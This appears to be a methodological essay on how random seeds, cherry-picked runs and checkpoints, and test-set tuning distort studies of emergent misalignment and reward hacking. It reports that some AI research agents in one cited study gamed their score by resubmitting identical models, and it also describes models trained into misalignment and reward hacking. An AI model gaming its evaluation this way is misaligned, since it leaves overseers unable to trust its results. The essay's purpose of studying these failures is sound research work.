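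The most variable results came from an experiment in which 90 training examples matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Models trained on these examples without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to questions formatted like the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. With no instruction at test time, nine of the ten largely stopped claiming to be Hitler.

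Whether the protection lasted varied widely between seeds. When the test prompt told the models to be funny when roleplaying, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. When the prompt repeated the original training instruction, the models made the claim almost every time.

The researchers excluded the model in which inoculation failed from these further tests. That is reasonable for a study of hidden triggers, but a developer deciding whether to use inoculation should include that model. One failure in ten runs gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 40% for the chance that the next run fails even the ordinary test.

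In these experiments, inoculation prompting still often reduced misalignment when a trigger was present, and two features of Anthropic's training seem to help. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, as models do in reinforcement learning, the training instruction triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate for another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, from 18.4% to 3.1%. However, all of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't measure how often triggers remain after reinforcement learning.

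### Chance, the model or the training set-up

Studies of these interventions have produced conflicting results, which could be due to lucky random seeds, differences between the models, or differences in how each group trained and tested them.

Chance is enough to explain the UK team's inoculation result. The experiment had only one run per instruction and low rates throughout, so it could easily have come out the other way. Chance does not explain the large effects well, because the runs did not overlap in the two comparisons that Jose and Stastny tested, and insecure code strongly affected DeepSeek-V3.1 with both seeds. But if failed attempts to produce emergent misalignment tend to go unpublished, the published effects will look more reliable than they are.

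The choice of starting model clearly matters. Among 13 models, including GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect of insecure code, and only models with more than 200 billion parameters were affected consistently. They acknowledge that a few very large models drive this correlation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well it would answer them afterward. If part of the outcome is settled before fine-tuning starts, new fine-tuning seeds will not remove the differences between starting models.

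But the starting model is only part of the explanation. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed no consistent effect when Schreiber and Goldstein trained it on insecure code, yet it became clearly misaligned when Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat. Another group trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Both learned to cheat often with almost no wider misalignment, although fine-tuning on bad examples could make them misaligned.

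Small details of the training data can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. As few as 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model, and further risky training did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further risky training could make the repaired model misaligned again.

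Extra seeds would not have exposed this mistake, because every run used the same mismatched data and would probably have shown the same recovery. The remedy is a better control group. Experiments on inoculation prompting also need a suitable control, such as a neutral instruction, which the UK team included among its six instructions.

The tests also differ. The UK team rewrote the scoring rules it had borrowed from Anthropic because the original rules counted confused or garbled answers from small models as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models and 13 training datasets on eight kinds of bad behavior and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Two groups could therefore report the same percentage reduction for interventions that removed different behaviors.

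The published studies changed the model, the training tasks and the scoring all at once, so comparing them cannot show which change caused a difference in results. A single group could separate these effects by training two models on two sets of tasks, with either an inoculation prompt or a neutral one, and scoring every run with the same tests. Five seeds for each combination would require 40 runs. The reinforcement learning in each of Jose and Stastny's runs lasted only 24 steps, so this experiment is probably feasible for a well-funded group. The tests should include prompts that resemble the training tasks, because without them the experiment could repeat the near-zero rates that Dubiński and colleagues found to be misleading.

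## Selection of runs, checkpoints and methods before reporting

The calculations in earlier sections assumed that researchers decided which results to report before seeing them. But they often try several versions of an intervention, train each one a few times and write up the version that worked. This turns run-to-run variance into bias, because a version that got good results by chance is more likely to be reported.

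### The best of ten equal interventions

Suppose a group tests ten interventions that all have the same true effect, μ. The measured effect of intervention i is μ + s·z_i, where s is the standard error and z_i is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The group reports the largest of the ten. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw lies below x, the chance that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰. The average of the largest draw is then

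∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the normal density. The reported effect is therefore too large by about 1.5 standard errors on average, even though the group made no mistake in measuring any of the interventions. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, describes this way of choosing as the most common one in reinforcement learning. Researchers pick the model with the highest mean score over several seeds, and its score tends to be too high.

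The table shows how much the reported reduction is overstated when an intervention has no effect, assuming that the rate at which identically trained agents pursue the proxy goal has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Interventions compared | Overstatement in standard errors | With 5 runs each | With 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 14 points | 7 points |
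| 50 | 2.25 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 24 points | 12 points |

Confirmation runs remove the bias, which training four times as many agents with each intervention would only halve. The group could train five agents with each of the ten interventions, pick the best intervention, train 20 new agents with it and report only those 20. Any luck that helped the intervention win does not carry over to new seeds, so the new average is unbiased however many interventions the group compared. Leaving aside the controls, this takes 70 runs, whereas training 20 agents with every intervention takes 200 and still leaves a bias of 7 points. Pooling the original five runs with the new 20 would bring back about 3 points of bias.

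Picking the best-scoring intervention is still sensible. If the true effects vary as much as the measurement error does, the best-scoring one is better than the average intervention, but about half of its apparent lead is due to chance.

Selection is especially misleading when failures are rare. Suppose each of ten interventions leaves a one in five chance that a training run produces a misgeneralizing agent. With five runs each, there is a 98% chance that at least one intervention will show no failures. Twenty confirmation runs of that intervention would include at least one failure 99% of the time.

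### Which seeds to show

Some researchers have selected among seeds of a single method. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it was "not uncommon" for reinforcement learning papers to report only the top few of several trials. Averaging the best three of ten runs overstates a method's mean score by about 1.07 standard deviations, or 21 points in the example above. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) simulated selecting the best runs, using 500 runs of one image classifier. The researchers drew ten runs at random, presented the best three as a "proposed method", and repeated this 1,000 times. Since there was no new method, any significant improvement was a false discovery.

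*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect of reporting the best seed on nearly 2,000 datasets. On its accuracy measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Random forests make random choices in training, and their best score was too high by 0.012 with five seeds and by 0.026 with 100. This growth, a factor of about 2.2, matches the prediction for normally distributed scores. For logistic regression, which gives the same model every time, the bias was exactly zero.

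A researcher can also search for a lucky seed unintentionally. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) points out that each small change to a model is also a new random draw, so repeated tweaking works much like trying many seeds. Competing teams do this collectively, and reviewers favor the best results.

Showing one seed is harmless if the rule for choosing it does not depend on the results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state in the caption that their single-seed maze maps show the first of eight seeds, and they applied the same rule to every method. The first seed is as likely to be unusually bad as unusually good. If they had shown the best of eight seeds for their preferred methods and the first for ordinary training, the maps would have exaggerated the difference between the methods.

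### Which checkpoint to test

An agent's goal can change during training, as it did for the agents in Elliott and colleagues' grid, so the choice of checkpoint can change the result. When a UK AI Security Institute team tried to replicate Anthropic's work on reward hacking, they tested every checkpoint of one run for misalignment. For the other runs, they picked by hand a checkpoint from just after reward hacking peaked.

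They disclosed this choice and released the checkpoints. They chose by hacking rate, not misalignment score, which suits their question of whether learning to hack makes a model misaligned. But the results describe models near their peak of hacking, which may differ from models at the end of training. Choosing by hand also means the selection can depend on judgment about where the peak is.

The same procedure would not work well in a test of an intervention. If the intervention prevents hacking, the treated runs have no peak, and the researcher has to choose some other moment to test them. The researcher can test both groups after the same fixed number of training steps, or at the same fixed set of checkpoints. Reporting the checkpoint with the least misgeneralization from each treated run would bias the result even with hundreds of agents, because every treated agent's score would be too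 good.

### Tuning on the test shift

Research on domain generalization shows how much tuning can matter. Researchers in this field train a classifier on data from several sources, or domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on a domain left out of training. By 2020 they had published dozens of algorithms that were supposed to do better than plain training, which minimizes the average error on all the training data.

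Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training with eight domain generalization algorithms on seven datasets. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, including the hyperparameter search, so that one lucky search could not decide the outcome, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

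"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" found that no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average, whichever of three methods was used to choose the settings. Its plain training also beat the best earlier results by 0.8 to 2 points on the four datasets where it made that comparison. The paper cautions that this doesn't refute the earlier work, because its plain training used a larger network and more varied training images, and some of the other algorithms might improve with the same changes. The published gains therefore depended partly on weak baselines, not only on unequal tuning.

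The results on Colored MNIST, a set of colored handwritten digits, are the most relevant to goal misgeneralization. The link between color and the correct label changes between domains, so color works as a shortcut in training and fails in testing. The table compares plain training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), an algorithm designed to train models that ignore such shortcuts.

| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
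|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's lead of nearly 12 points appeared only when the researchers chose the settings using the test domain. The lead was too large to be luck, since the standard errors were 0.2 and 0.3 points, and confirmation runs with new seeds would have reproduced it. The test data helped the researchers find settings that made the model ignore color. But a developer who does not know how the world will change after release cannot choose settings this way.

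A group working on CoinRun could easily make the mistake of tuning an intervention until agents collect randomly placed coins and then reporting results on randomly placed coins. Leaving the control agents at their default settings would make the comparison worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the same learning rate, discount factor and other basic settings for every method.

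*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single setting can reverse a comparison. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether SGD or Adam, two common training algorithms, produces better image classifiers. Bell and colleagues compared them over a wide range of learning rates and found that SGD was better in a large middle region and Adam outside it. They recommend multiverse analysis, an idea from psychology in which researchers list the reasonable choices they could have made and show how the result changes across them.

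### Experiments that nobody publishes

Publication is a further round of selection. If 20 groups each test a useless intervention, and each has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant benefit, the chance that at least one group finds a benefit is about 40%. If only groups that find a benefit publish, readers will not see the failed experiments.

There is some evidence of unpublished failures in work on emergent misalignment. A researcher commenting on the study that trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 wrote that several groups, some of them before Anthropic's paper, had tried to induce emergent misalignment by teaching models to cheat, and that these attempts went unpublished because they failed. The comment is secondhand and gives no number, so I would not use it to estimate how often such attempts fail, but it is consistent with the mixed results of the published replications.

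Choosing where to test a remedy can make it look better, whereas such missing experiments would not do so directly. Suppose a group trains ten standard agents, picks the one that ignores the coin most often, and compares it with a new agent trained with an intervention that has no effect. If the standard deviation between agents is 20 points, the new agent will look 31 points better on average. Training new control agents alongside the treated ones would remove this error.

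Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, found a similar problem with datasets. A large supply of them makes false claims easier, because a researcher has more results to choose from. The same applies to a group that tries an intervention in a dozen mazes and reports only the three in which it worked.

### Choosing among 150 AI-generated methods

AI agents can now test far more interventions than a human team, so selection effects matter more. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then used what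 it learned to propose another. The score combined three to five public benchmarks. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and each winner was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods.

Chen and colleagues used separate data to choose a method and to test it. The agents could see their scores on the main benchmarks but did not know about a further held-out benchmark. The researchers chose whichever of the leading methods had the best held-out result. They then tested it with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behavior in another over several turns of conversation. Because they had not used Petri to choose the method, picking the top scorer did not inflate its Petri results.

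The winning methods did better than the untrained models in almost all the Petri tests. For all ten failures, the top method on the main benchmarks also improved the held-out score. The researchers had identified the top method without using the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect, ten improvements out of ten would occur about once in 1,000 tries.

The tests were new, but most of the training runs were not. Chen and colleagues do not report retraining the winning methods on the same small models with new seeds. They did apply each winning method to a larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the improvement persisted. Together, these new training runs are good evidence that the methods work more than once, but they do not show how often a given method would fail on its original model.

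The best evidence that the gains are real is the performance of lower-ranked methods, which the researchers also tested with Petri for two failures. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Luck contributes little to the score of a method in the middle of a ranking, so selection cannot be the main cause of these reductions, though it may explain the winner's lead over the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, including a limit on how safe such small models can become.

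The comparison with human researchers is less reliable. Twenty-eight researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the team trained each with three seeds. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But if every method had been equally good, the best of 150 single AI runs would have beaten the best of four human ideas, each averaged over three runs, by about two standard deviations of the run-to-run noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum biases the AI result upward. They don't treat the comparison as direct, both for this reason and because the humans could not revise their ideas.

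Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers excluded all 39, and none was a reported winner. Scoring many honest methods can have a similar effect. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods were variations on one recipe, so scoring them partly amounted to trying the same recipe with many seeds.

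Selection can also hide a loss of general ability. Methods had to pass tests of general ability to be eligible, but these tests rejected only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods scored lower at following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. An agent that tries 150 methods under such a loose limit will tend to find some that come close to it.

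### Deciding in advance

Preregistration means writing down the important choices before seeing any results. For an intervention against goal misgeneralization, these include the tests, the cut-off, the number of runs, the training length and the rule for picking a winner. Chen and colleagues automated part of this by requiring each agent to describe its method in a short paper before training and not letting it edit the paper after seeing the score. A public register of planned experiments would also help with unpublished failures, because readers could count the experiments that were never published.

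Preregistration does not prevent a group from tuning its preferred method more than the control, so the control needs the same number of tuning attempts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that the procedure for choosing settings is part of the algorithm, which implies that each run in the comparison should include its own search for settings. They also recommend that researchers disclose and limit any tuning on the test domain. In their study, they allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test domain, one per setting at the end of training.

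A group also needs at least one test shift that it never uses during development. Chen and colleagues showed why by letting a team of agents improve a model's resistance to prompt injection on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. Of two related benchmarks the agents had not used, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. In CoinRun, a group could develop an intervention on levels with randomly placed coins and save levels with two coins, or a coin of a new color, for the final test.

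The final comparison should use new agents on the held-out shift. Confirmation runs on the old test are not enough, since new seeds there would not have exposed the prompt-injection method. With 20 treated agents and 20 controls, the comparison would take about a day on one graphics processor in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, but about seven weeks for full CoinRun agents. A group without the resources for this can still report how many interventions it tried. If readers know that the group picked the best of ten, with five runs each and a spread of 20 points between agents, they can work out that luck alone could account for about 14 points of the improvement.
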